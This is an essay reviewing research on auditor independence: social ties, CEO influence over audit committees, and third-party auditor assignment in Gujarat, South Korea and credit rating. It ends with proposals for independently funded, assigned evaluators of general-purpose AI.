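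Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as the client's executives with auditors who had not. The connected auditors gave more favourable opinions, above all to companies in financial distress, where a warning matters most. Their clients had higher abnormal accruals and more often had to restate profits downwards. Share prices responded less to these companies' reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less. Connected auditors earned higher fees. The effect of school ties was weaker when the audit firm was large or the auditor and client were far apart, according to CUHK Business School, perhaps because large firms have more reputation to lose and people who live far apart meet less often.

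A later study of Chinese companies is close to a replication. In *Do Alumni Relationships between Executive Directors and Auditors Matter for Financial Reporting Quality*, Wang, Chen and Zhang used data from 2009 to 2019 and again found more earnings management where auditors and executive directors had attended the same university. The result therefore holds in a different period, but it has not yet been shown in another country.

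Ties within the audit team also matter. In China, two people sign each audit report, one who mainly runs the fieldwork and one who mainly reviews it. Chen, Chen and Xiao (2025), in *Do social ties between two signatory auditors affect audit quality and firm value?*, concluded that sharing a university, home region or employer does more harm than good. Deng, Zhang and Liu, in *Auditors' hometown ties and audit quality*, found lower audit quality when both signatories came from the same hometown, although the effect was weaker at the ten largest firms. A second reviewer is a safeguard under the international ethics code, but a reviewer who is a friend of the auditor offers less protection.

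### Auditors who go to work for clients

When an auditor takes a job with a client, the client gains someone who knows how the audit firm works and may still have friends on the audit team. He may know how closely the team tests each account. The people who now check his figures may have been his juniors, and some of them may hope to get jobs with the client too.

The evidence on such moves is mixed. He and colleagues cite American studies by Menon and Williams (2004), Lennox (2005) and Baber and colleagues (2013), which found that executives' past employment at audit firms lowered the quality of audits and earnings. They also cite studies by Geiger and colleagues (2008) and by Naiker and Sharma (2009, with a further study in 2013), which found no threat to independence and some signs of better audits.

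Part of the disagreement may come from the jobs that former auditors take. Naiker and Sharma found that companies with former audit partners on their audit committees had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. A committee member's job is to question the accounts, so his knowledge of auditing helps shareholders. A finance chief prepares the accounts and could use the same knowledge to hide an error. The American cooling-off rule largely follows this distinction, since it concentrates on roles with influence over the accounts. It does less about the period before a move, when an auditor may already be trying to impress a future employer before applying for a job.

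### The case for ties

Auditors depend on what people tell them, because much of what they need to know, such as which manager is under pressure to meet a target, appears in no document. People are more candid about sensitive matters with someone they trust. A field study cited by He and colleagues found that open communication by the client's management was essential to an effective audit. A committee member who trusts the auditor may also support her more firmly when she wants a correction that management opposes. In DeAngelo's terms, a tie could therefore make an auditor more likely both to find an error and to report it.

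Research on lending supports the idea that ties carry useful information. In Engelberg and colleagues (2012), companies whose managers had personal links to managers at their bank got cheaper loans and later performed better, which would be surprising if the bankers had just been doing favours for friends. Schmidt (2009) found that the value of ties depends on what a board has to do. Friendly boards did better in mergers where the company most needed its directors' advice and worse in those that called for close monitoring. Auditors mostly monitor, so Schmidt's results count against friendly auditors more than for them.

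Some of the favourable evidence comes from auditing. Kwon and Yi (2012) found that social ties between auditors and chief executives in Korea were associated with better accruals and higher fees. This finding, from another economy where personal networks matter a great deal, is the most direct contradiction of the Chinese results.

In *Competence vs. Independence*, Defond, Li and colleagues (2024) examined a different kind of connection, between Chinese auditors and the business community around their clients. They found that auditors with strong local business and government connections had clients with fewer financial irregularities, and they conclude that the gain in competence outweighed any loss of independence. This does not contradict the studies of school ties, because an auditor can know a client's suppliers and local officials without being a friend of its finance chief. A supplier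 might tell her, for example, that a reported order never existed. Another possible explanation for the finding is that well-connected auditors hear which companies to avoid and end up with more honest clients.

For an AI evaluator, the corresponding distinction would be between knowing the field and being close to the people under review. A tester who has worked at several developers may know where models are usually weak. By analogy with the auditing studies, that experience helps as long as the tester has no friends on the team whose model they are testing.

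### What the data cannot settle

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing audits with ties to audits without them, and nobody assigned the ties at random. In *A Tale of Two Intermediaries*, He, Pittman and colleagues (2024) found that social connections between investment bankers and auditors significantly increased the chance that they worked on the same stock market flotation. Fracassi and Tate found in *External Networking* that powerful chief executives add more directors from their own networks. The executives may have harmless reasons, such as knowing who is good. But if a domineering chief executive fills the board with friends and also pushes the accounts to the limit, his company will have both ties and poor accounts, even if the friendships changed nothing.

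He and colleagues reply that people form school ties long before an audit, so bad accounts cannot have caused them. They add that in China the controlling shareholder usually chooses the audit firm in effect, and the firm then decides which individuals do the work. This rules out some explanations but leaves open the important possibility that a company that wants a lenient audit may look for an old classmate, since the decision to bring the two people together is more recent than their tie. Wang and colleagues used a fixed-effect model, which removes stable differences, typically those between companies. It cannot remove a change that brings in a friendly auditor and aggressive accounting at the same time.

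A shared university is also a poor measure of friendship. Large universities have thousands of graduates a year, most of whom never meet. Random error alone would make the effect of friendship look smaller than it is. But people who attended the same university may also have similar training or come from the same city, and then the estimates partly reflect those similarities. He and colleagues added to the uncertainty by treating executives and directors whose published profiles listed no education as if they had not been to college. Regulators would face the same measurement problem, and Cooley notes that commentators on the American study doubted whether anyone could define "social ties" precisely enough for a rule.

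Another weakness is that much of the evidence relies on abnormal accruals. The PCAOB reported in 2011 that its staff had found no direct statistical relationship between the size of a company's abnormal accruals and the chance that inspectors would find a failed audit. In their own data, He and colleagues found no consistent link between school ties and abnormal accruals, although Guan and colleagues did find one for ties with executives. The results on restatements and penalties deserve more weight because they record errors that someone found, but they would mislead if regulators looked harder at companies with well-known connections.

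The results may not hold in countries with different institutions. CUHK Business School describes China as an economy with weak law enforcement where personal networks matter a great deal, and both conditions could make ties more harmful there. American researchers could not run the same test at the time because the names of individual auditors were not public.

A large change in the odds also does not necessarily mean a large loss to investors. Based on the estimate by Doxey and colleagues, if every American audit had a school tie, and ties increased restatements there by as much as in China, the annual loss around restatements would rise by less than one basis point of market value. The true loss would probably be higher, because an auditor reluctant to embarrass a friend is also likely to leave more errors that are never discovered.

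## Executive influence over who oversees and hires the auditor

An auditor who has no personal ties to anyone at a client may still depend on its executives to keep the job. American law gives the audit committee the power to hire and dismiss the auditor, so executives who want a compliant auditor have to influence the committee. They can affect who sits on it, or steer its choice of audit firm while leaving its formal power intact, as the accounting chief did in the 2014 tender.

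### What an honest report can cost the auditor

DeAngelo explained in 1981 why future fees can weaken an auditor's independence. An audit firm spends a lot getting to know a new client in the first year, and a company that changes auditors has to go through this again with the next firm. The incumbent can therefore charge more than another year's audit costs it. It would lose this margin if dismissed, so it has a reason to please whoever decides on dismissal.

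Suppose an audit firm expects to earn a margin of $0.2 million a year from a client for the next five years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent the five payments have a present value of:

0.2/1.1 + 0.2/1.1² + 0.2/1.1³ + 0.2/1.1⁴ + 0.2/1.1⁵ ≈ $0.76 million

The auditor then finds an error that the finance chief wants to leave in the accounts. A false report carries an expected penalty of $0.3 million, for example a one in ten chance of fines, damages and lost business worth $3 million. An honest report carries no penalty, but the firm may lose the client.

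| Chance that honesty leads to dismissal | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false report | Cheaper for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ $0.46 million | $0.3 million | False report |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.76 ≈ $0.08 million | $0.3 million | Honest report |

The two courses cost the same when the chance of dismissal is about 40 per cent. The fee, the error and the penalty are the same in both rows, but the chance of dismissal differs. It depends largely on whether the audit committee would side with the auditor or with the finance chief. A committee that owes its seats to the executives, or lets them decide who does the audit, could move the auditor from the lower row to the upper one.

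The calculation leaves out conscience, and many auditors would report the error whatever the consequences for them. It also treats the audit firm as one person, although the partner in charge may fear losing the client more than the firm does. Regulators can also raise the expected penalty for not reporting the error. At $0.5 million, reporting it would be cheaper even with a 60 per cent risk of dismissal. By analogy, an AI evaluator faces the same kind of choice, though it may have more to lose in access to the next model than in fees.

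### How chief executives influence who sits on the committee

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive could have colleagues on the audit committee. Klein (1998), in *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity*, found more insiders on the committees of companies with more powerful chief executives. Today audit committee members must be independent. The chief executive may not sit on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, but can still talk to its members.

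Directors think this influence is common. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites one set of interviews in which 73 per cent of directors said chief executives influenced the selection of audit committee members under the new rules. In another set, 53 per cent said chief executives had significant influence on the nomination of new directors. Such studies usually have small samples, but directors have little reason to exaggerate how much the executives they oversee influenced their selection.

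The technology company Hewlett-Packard (HP) shows how a chief executive can take part in choosing directors without breaking the rule. Four of HP's most outspoken directors decided not to stand for re-election, and an ad hoc committee that included the chief executive looked for replacements. According to Cooley's *CEO/Board Relationships*, ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, objected that the chief executive was too involved in remaking the board. HP answered that the ad hoc committee had only acted as a search firm, since the nominating committee vetted the candidates and the full board approved them. That may be accurate, but a committee that vets a shortlist does not consider people who were left off it.

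Executives can still have influence after a director joins the board. Neither of the two big American stock exchanges specifies who appoints the chairs of board committees. Bedford and colleagues cite a third set of interviews, in which half of the governance committee members said that chief executives were often heavily involved. Kim found that directors with financial ties to the company received substantially more committee work when the chief executive helped assign it. Giving these directors more committee work was associated with lower company value and weaker operating performance afterwards.

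Chief executives have legitimate reasons to help choose directors. They know which skills the board lacks, and good candidates will want to meet them before accepting. A weak audit committee can also hurt them, because a reporting scandal often ends with the chief executive's dismissal. But missing a profit forecast can reduce their pay this year, and a strict committee makes it harder to meet the forecast by adjusting the accounts. The investor Warren Buffett told his shareholders in 2020 that chief executives prefer "cocker spaniels" to "pit bulls" as directors. Whether they get such directors, and whether this makes the accounts less reliable, are empirical questions.

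### Co-opted members

A co-opted member is a director who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. If a chief executive started in 2020 and three of the four audit committee members joined the board later, the committee's co-option is 0.75. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) developed the measure for whole boards in *Co-opted Boards*. Where co-option was higher, the chief executive's departure was less closely linked to poor performance, and the chief executive's pay was higher without being correspondingly more sensitive to performance. *Co-opted Boards* also found that the share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office explained the board's monitoring better than the share of all independent directors, regardless of when they joined.

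*The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) applied the measure to audit committees. Companies with more co-opted committees had larger abnormal accruals, whether these raised or lowered profit, and, more tellingly, more misstatements in their accounts.

Co-option is an imperfect measure of influence. Directors retire, so after ten years almost any chief executive has a largely co-opted committee, even one who never suggested a candidate. Part of what the studies attribute to co-option may instead be an effect of long service, or of differences between companies that keep a chief executive for ten years and those with a new one.

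*Director Connectedness* (2018) partly answers this objection with a narrower comparison. It studies directors with many connections, who may hear more and so monitor better. Well-connected audit committee members improved financial reporting if they were independent and had joined before the chief executive, but the effect was not statistically significant for co-opted members. A chief executive's long service cannot easily explain why connections help one group and apparently not the other. However, finding a significant effect in only one group is weaker evidence of a difference than testing the difference directly.

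Co-option is a more practical warning sign than friendship because anyone can work it out from two sets of public dates, without relying on a director to judge how close he is to the chief executive.

### Powerful chief executives and accounting experts

The chief executive's influence may affect the skills of audit committee members as well as their loyalties. American companies must disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if it does not, explain why. Bedford and colleagues studied a narrower group, accounting experts, who have prepared or audited a public company's accounts themselves, for example as finance chief or audit partner. These experts know where to look for doubtful estimates, and earlier research generally found better financial reporting where the committee had one.

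*CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011), a study of misreporting before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, examined accounting expertise together with how companies chose directors. Bedford and colleagues cite it both as evidence that accounting experts help prevent and detect serious manipulation and as a reason to include influence over nominations in any measure of a chief executive's power.

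The study's own index of power has 12 yes-or-no items. A chief executive scores one point each for chairing the board, founding the company and serving longer than the sample's median chief executive. Other items cover factors such as shareholdings, relative pay, seats on other boards and a degree from an elite university. The last three items concern ties to the nominating committee. The average score was 4.37. The sample covers American listed companies from 2006 to 2017, with 21,039 observations, each for one company in one year.

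In an average year, 13 per cent of companies appointed an accounting expert to the audit committee. Each additional point of chief executive power was associated with a fall of one percentage point in that rate. A company at the 75th percentile of power was about 23 per cent less likely to appoint an expert than one at the 25th, a difference of about three appointments a year per 100 companies. Where the committee had an expert, that expert was 3.9 per cent less likely to chair it at a company at the 75th percentile than at one at the 25th. The chair sets the agenda and is briefed by the finance chief and the auditor before meetings, so an expert who is not the chair has less influence.

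The experts on the committees of powerful chief executives were also less experienced, had lower professional status and more often had social ties to the chief executive. Bedford and colleagues then tested whether this mattered for the accounts by looking at companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of earnings management. Companies with powerful chief executives and high abnormal accruals did so more often when the committee's experts were weak, but they found no significant link when the experts were strong.

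Perhaps accounting experts simply refuse to work with domineering chief executives. Bedford and colleagues could not see who had turned down a seat, so they looked for indirect signs:

- Some American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors. If experts were avoiding powerful chief executives for fear of lawsuits, they should have become more willing to join in those states, but the gap remained.
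- A seat at one of *Fortune* magazine's "Most Admired Companies" should tempt an expert who worries about reputation. The gap did not shrink at these companies either.
- Experts left companies with powerful chief executives less often than they left others.
- These companies paid their experts less, although a reluctant expert should have asked for more.

The first two checks are fairly persuasive. The other two are weaker, because the experts who minded most would never have joined, and those who stayed for lower pay may have had few other offers. Bedford and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking separately at experienced and socially independent experts, who also earned less under powerful chief executives.

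Public pressure can limit a chief executive's influence over who sits on the audit committee. After the online voucher company Groupon had to restate its accounts, critics pointed out that its audit committee had no accounting expert. Within months, Groupon appointed a former vice chair of the audit firm Deloitte to lead the committee. But outsiders can apply such pressure only to what they can see, and they can check whether a committee has an accountant much more easily than they can judge whether that accountant will stand up to the chief executive.

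### What auditors do when the committee is weak

If the audit committee's support matters to auditors, they should give in to management more readily when the chief executive controls the committee. Cohen and co-authors tested this in *The Impact on Auditor Judgments of CEO Influence on Audit Committee Independence*, an experiment in which audit partners and managers decided how much of a needed correction to a company's accounts to waive. The researchers varied the chief executive's influence over the committee's independence and the strength of management's incentives to manage earnings.

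Auditors waived more of the correction when management had little incentive to manage earnings, which makes sense because an error is then more likely to be honest. When the incentive was strong, auditors waived more if the chief executive had a lot of influence over the committee than if he had little.

Shareholders most need the auditor to be strict when strong incentives are combined with a dependent committee. An auditor who thought only about risk would become stricter in that case, because the company's own oversight is poor. The participants became less strict, which suggests that they were also considering whether anyone would support them in a dispute. In terms of the earlier calculation, they behaved as if honesty would hurt them more when the committee was weak.

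The experiment involved no real client or fee. Without a fee at stake, participants may have been braver than they would be at work. They may also have been more lenient, because nobody could sue them over a hypothetical company.

In *Management’s Undue Influence over Audit Committee Members*, Berglund, Draeger and Sterin looked for the same behaviour in real audits. They measured influence by comparing how long the executives and the audit committee members had served, because an executive who was there first has had a chance to influence the members' selection and usually knows the company better than they do. Auditors were less likely to give a financially distressed company a going-concern opinion when its executives had served longer relative to the committee.

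Long-serving executives may also have steered their companies through earlier crises, which could justify fewer warnings. That makes it harder to explain Berglund and colleagues' other finding, that companies with greater management influence also did more opinion shopping (choosing or keeping an auditor according to the opinion it is likely to give). An executive confident that his company will survive would have less reason to shop for a favourable opinion, though he might still do so if he thought the current auditor too cautious.

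### Who chooses the audit firm

A strong audit committee can still leave the choice of audit firm to the executives. In the tender that Fiolleau and colleagues followed, the lead partner had reached the end of the term allowed by a rotation rule, and the company used the change to invite bids from other firms. Management in effect chose the new firm. The rule was meant to protect independence by breaking up old relationships between auditors and executives, but here it also gave the executives a chance to choose the next auditor.

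*The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024) studied eight large Dutch companies and came to a similar conclusion. The visible part of the process followed best-practice guides, some of them written by audit firms, and companies rated the bids on scorecards, but the scores were not binding. Behind the scenes, companies paid more attention to whether they could work well with the auditor, and management took part in every step. The committee's role was limited, partly because management deals with the auditors every day.

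The study covered only eight companies in one country, but it gives a convincing explanation of why management's opinion counts for so much. The companies saw hardly any difference in quality between the bidders and did not know how much work their audit would need. With little else to separate the bids, they relied on how much they trusted the people. An executive who has worked with one of the bidders for years then seems to have the most useful information.

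The usual selection criteria leave plenty of room for such preferences. According to Tapestry Networks, audit committees give considerable weight to the proposed team, including the people who will deal regularly with management. That is sensible, since an audit goes badly if the two sides cannot talk to each other, but the finance chief is likely to have the strongest opinion on who those people should be.

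Audit committees do sometimes use their power. In a UK government case study of one company's audit tender, management began the search by asking the Big Four and three other firms about their services, which showed who might take part. Management planned to hold the tender the following year, but the audit committee pressed for an earlier one and got it. The company still invited only the Big Four, after deciding that no other firm could handle its complexity and global reach.

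Influence over hiring matters less if the committee supports the auditor during the audit, but the committee may not hear about the disputes in which its support would matter. Interviews with Big Four partners in the American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* suggest that auditors and management usually settle contentious accounting issues before they reach the committee. The partners averaged almost 27 years' experience. Management may have accepted the auditor's correction in full, or the auditor may have given up part of it, and a committee that sees only the agreed figures cannot tell which happened.

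The same partners reported more informal contact with committee chairs than in the past. This contact lets an auditor raise a problem before giving in to management, provided she expects the chair to listen.

### Who negotiates the fee

The audit committee also has formal responsibility for the auditor's pay, but Elaine Mauldin, an accounting professor, told Whitehouse (2014) that at many companies "it is still primarily the CFO who calls the shots". (The CFO is the finance chief.)

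A study described in Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* looked at a recession in which many companies cut their audit fees. It ranked finance chiefs and audit committees by length of service and divided each ranking into quartiles. The recession brought no cut in fees at companies where the committee ranked two quartiles above the finance chief, but the cut was twice as large as usual where the finance chief ranked two quartiles above the committee. Other measures of power gave similar results. The chief executive's length of service made no difference to the balance of power between the finance chief and the committee.

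A recession hits companies regardless of who is on their audit committees, so this comparison is more informative than one between fees in an ordinary year. It could still mislead, because companies with long-serving finance chiefs might have had more to save.

Lower fees may harm an audit by reducing the hours the firm can afford to spend on it, but they do not necessarily make the auditor less independent. If the finance chief in the invented example bargained the yearly margin down from $0.2 million to $0.1 million, the client would be worth only $0.38 million to the audit firm. A 60 per cent chance of dismissal would then mean an expected loss of about $0.23 million, less than the expected penalty for a false report, so the auditor would be freer to report honestly. The finance chief threatens independence when he can make the fee depend on what the auditor reports. If he can halve the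 margin only after an unwelcome report, he can threaten the firm with a loss of $0.38 million without dismissing it.

### Do powerful executives cause poor accounts?

Most of these studies compare different companies, so they share a weakness with the research on social ties. A domineering chief executive may cause both a co-opted committee and poor accounts, in which case a stricter committee might not improve the accounts much.

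Researchers usually respond by comparing companies that resemble each other. Bedford and colleagues used propensity score matching, which pairs companies that have powerful chief executives with companies that don't but looked about equally likely to, based on characteristics such as size and profitability. Their results held after matching. But matching works only on what researchers can measure, so it can't directly account for traits such as a chief executive's temper. Bedford and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between companies limit what they can conclude about causes.

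The waiver experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set how much influence the chief executive had, so hidden weaknesses in the companies cannot explain the difference in what auditors waived. The experiment is the best evidence that auditors react to a chief executive's influence over the committee, but it covers only one decision in an invented case and does not show how often such cases arise.

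Another approach uses the reforms of the early 2000s, which forced some companies to change their boards while others already met the new rules. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* compares these two groups. Suppose, for example, that fraud fell from 4 to 2 cases per 100 companies where the board had to change, and from 3 to 2.5 where it did not. The second group's fall of 0.5 shows roughly what would have happened without the new rules, so the rules would account for the remaining 1.5. A company that was always badly run does not distort the result, because the method compares changes in fraud rather than its level.

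The study found that requiring more independent directors on the whole board significantly reduced fraud. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and banning most non-audit services had none. This is good evidence that rules requiring independence in form can work. The weaker result for audit committees is harder to interpret. The full board may matter more because it can dismiss the chief executive, or some of the new committee members may have been independent on paper but close to the chief executive in practice.

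The reforms changed how many directors met the written tests, but not how much say the chief executive had in choosing them. A comparable test of the chief executive's influence would need a change outside the companies' control that removed that influence at some companies but not others. Bedford and colleagues come closest by also examining companies that replaced a powerful chief executive with a less powerful one. However, companies rarely replace a powerful chief executive without a reason, and the crisis that led to the replacement may also bring in better accountants.

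There is even less evidence that audits get worse when executives steer the choice of firm. The field studies show that management often has a large say, but they did not measure whether the chosen firms missed more errors. Vandennieuwenhuysen also found some evidence that audit quality was higher where a partner's experience matched the client's characteristics, so executives who insist on a partner who knows their kind of business may sometimes get a better audit. An audit committee could check for that experience itself, without relying on the finance chief's opinion of who would be easy to work with.

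## When someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor

Executives nearly everywhere still have some say over the auditor, so comparing companies cannot show what would happen if executives had none. Stronger evidence comes from pollution control in India, where researchers picked factories at random to lose the choice of auditor and let the others keep it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

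Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off a firm that filed a false report. Yet plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements.

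Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to such audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010 they placed 233 of them by lot in a new scheme and left 240 under the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
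- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They made these back-checks unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much readings of that pollutant vary, and averaged the differences into a score for each auditor. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top earned 50 percent more per audit, and the plant's opinion of the report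 did not affect this pay.

Late in the second year the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old scheme. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent were over it in the back-checks. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, against 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-check readings.

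Some firms worked under both schemes at the same time, 15 out of 34 in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen it. The false reports therefore came largely from the terms on which auditors worked, not simply from a difference in honesty between the firms in each scheme. The old scheme's rules on rotation and certification had not prevented false reports.

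Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the readings of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above them. This fits the regulator's record, which gave those plants the most reason to expect action on an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit.

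### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A flat fee from a pool would achieve little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the measurements, and without back-checks an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant.

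Some evidence suggests which parts of the scheme mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Nobody randomised the timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Back-checks may also have mattered. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old scheme, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. A recent back-check made no such difference at plants in the new scheme, where checks were already routine.

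Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of who appoints the auditor. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors hired and fired the auditor. They could observe violations of independence directly, which is impossible in real audits. Giving investors this power significantly reduced the share of violations, which increased the total economic gains in the market.

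In a later experiment, *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire, 2019) had an independent third party, rather than investors, hire auditors at random and told the auditors that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose, although random hiring gave auditors no reward for good work. It rose further when the third party took their accuracy into account. This suggests that taking the appointment away from managers helps by itself and that rewarding accuracy adds to the gain. However, the experiment changed both who hired the auditors and whom they were told to serve. Laboratory auditors also have no long-standing client or career at stake, so these studies are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

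### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea has taken the choice of auditor away from companies in several ways. Until 1984 the accountants' professional institute assigned auditors. Audits had a poor reputation, supposedly because auditors who were certain of getting work had no incentive to improve. Companies then chose their own auditors, but quality remained poor, which observers blamed on unrestrained competition. In 1991 the regulator began to designate auditors for selected companies, such as those that had changed auditors for unacceptable reasons, had heavy debts or had failed a review of their accounts.

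Early studies of this system disagree. Kim and Yi (2009) found lower abnormal accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that had never had one. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, reproduced that result, but it changed when they also compared each designated company with itself in the years when it chose its own auditor. They found no consistent improvement on any of several measures. During designation, abnormal accruals were larger and auditors worked fewer hours. A later version of the study, by Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), reached the same conclusion.

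These results cast doubt on designation as Korea then practised it, but they are weaker evidence against third-party appointment in general. The regulator chose the auditor when a company looked troubled, and such a company may have odd accruals however good its auditor is. Most designations lasted only a year or two, and about half the companies kept the same auditor afterwards, so an auditor who hoped to stay still had a reason to please the client. Bae and colleagues checked this by looking at designations of more than three years, where the rules forced the auditor to leave anyway, and again found no gain.

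A 2018 audit reform introduced periodic designation, which has operated since 2020. A listed company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator then appoints one for the next three. This allows a fairer test of designation, because a company's turn depends more on the calendar than on its problems. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designated companies smoothed their profits less from year to year, which they take as a sign of better reporting.

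A Korean study, *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025), also found that audit quality improved under periodic designation and declined afterwards. But designated auditors did no better overall than freely chosen auditors who had served the same number of years, and did better only where they put in more effort. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra work, which a regulator could also require of auditors chosen by companies.

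The extra work is expensive. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*, the average fee for listed companies rose by 82 per cent between 2017 and 2020. A later survey by the companies' own association found that it had risen from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million. The reform also introduced standard audit hours, so designation explains only part of the increase. Still, a company has little bargaining power over the fee of an auditor it cannot refuse. About half of listed companies were under designation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

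Companies also dispute that the audits are better. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports their argument that designated auditors accept only the most widely used accounting treatments, and that this could explain why abnormal accruals fell. The objection is fair, because an auditor who rejects every unusual estimate will reduce abnormal accruals, including those that gave investors useful information.

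Designation can also pair a company with an unsuitable auditor. Under the older system, the regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched them down the two lists. Companies could hardly predict which auditor they would get, so they couldn't cultivate one in advance, but the procedure ignored whether the auditor knew the industry. The Dutch evidence suggests that this knowledge matters, because it indicates that a partner's relevant experience may improve the audit. After every forced change, the new auditor also lacks what the previous one had learned about the client. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year at a time for complex work such as financial audits.

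Another way to limit these costs is to use designation mainly as a threat. *A Modest Proposal for Auditor Independence*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a plan by the accounting scholar Salterio. He expects companies to keep cleaner books if they could otherwise lose control over the cost of their audit. The company would still pay, but the regulator would have to approve the fee.

### Credit ratings

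Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer of a security usually chooses the agency and pays it, and this ordinary arrangement can fail badly even when the agencies are large and well known. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026). Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors who relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

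Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, which points to the fee as a cause of the difference. DeAngelo's argument that large firms protect their reputations evidently has limits.

Congress addressed the problem in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which, according to Bae and colleagues, required the SEC to set up a system that would take the choice of rating agency away from the issuer. Yet in 2013 Duflo and colleagues still knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, including rating agencies. South Korea's designation of auditors arguably was one, but they were right that such reforms are rare. Companies that would lose the choice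 have a strong interest in opposing them.

### Plans for an AI evaluation fund

Kalkar and colleagues use the rating agencies as a warning about AI, where developers can also shop for a lenient evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), an earlier proposal, relies on the industry to solve the problem itself. Developers would pay into a common fund, for instance 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A developer that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the first members and provide the initial money.

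This plan could start without a new law, but it would depend on the companies' consent. A developer that disliked its evaluator could stop contributing, and an association of developers would have a large part in setting up the fund.

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make the payments compulsory. Several of them work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would benefit from guaranteed funding. Their plan is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that assess AI systems against stated criteria. An oversight body, which could be a government agency or a standalone institution, would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would handle the money and the assignments:

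1. The administrator collects fees from developers on a sliding scale that reflects the expected workload.
2. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan for it. A committee first judges their expertise and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
3. The developer may object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but cannot pick another.
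4. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The fee does not depend on whether the result is favourable, and an IVO earns nothing extra for finding more failures.

The plans differ from the audit schemes in who chooses, who pays and who checks the work.

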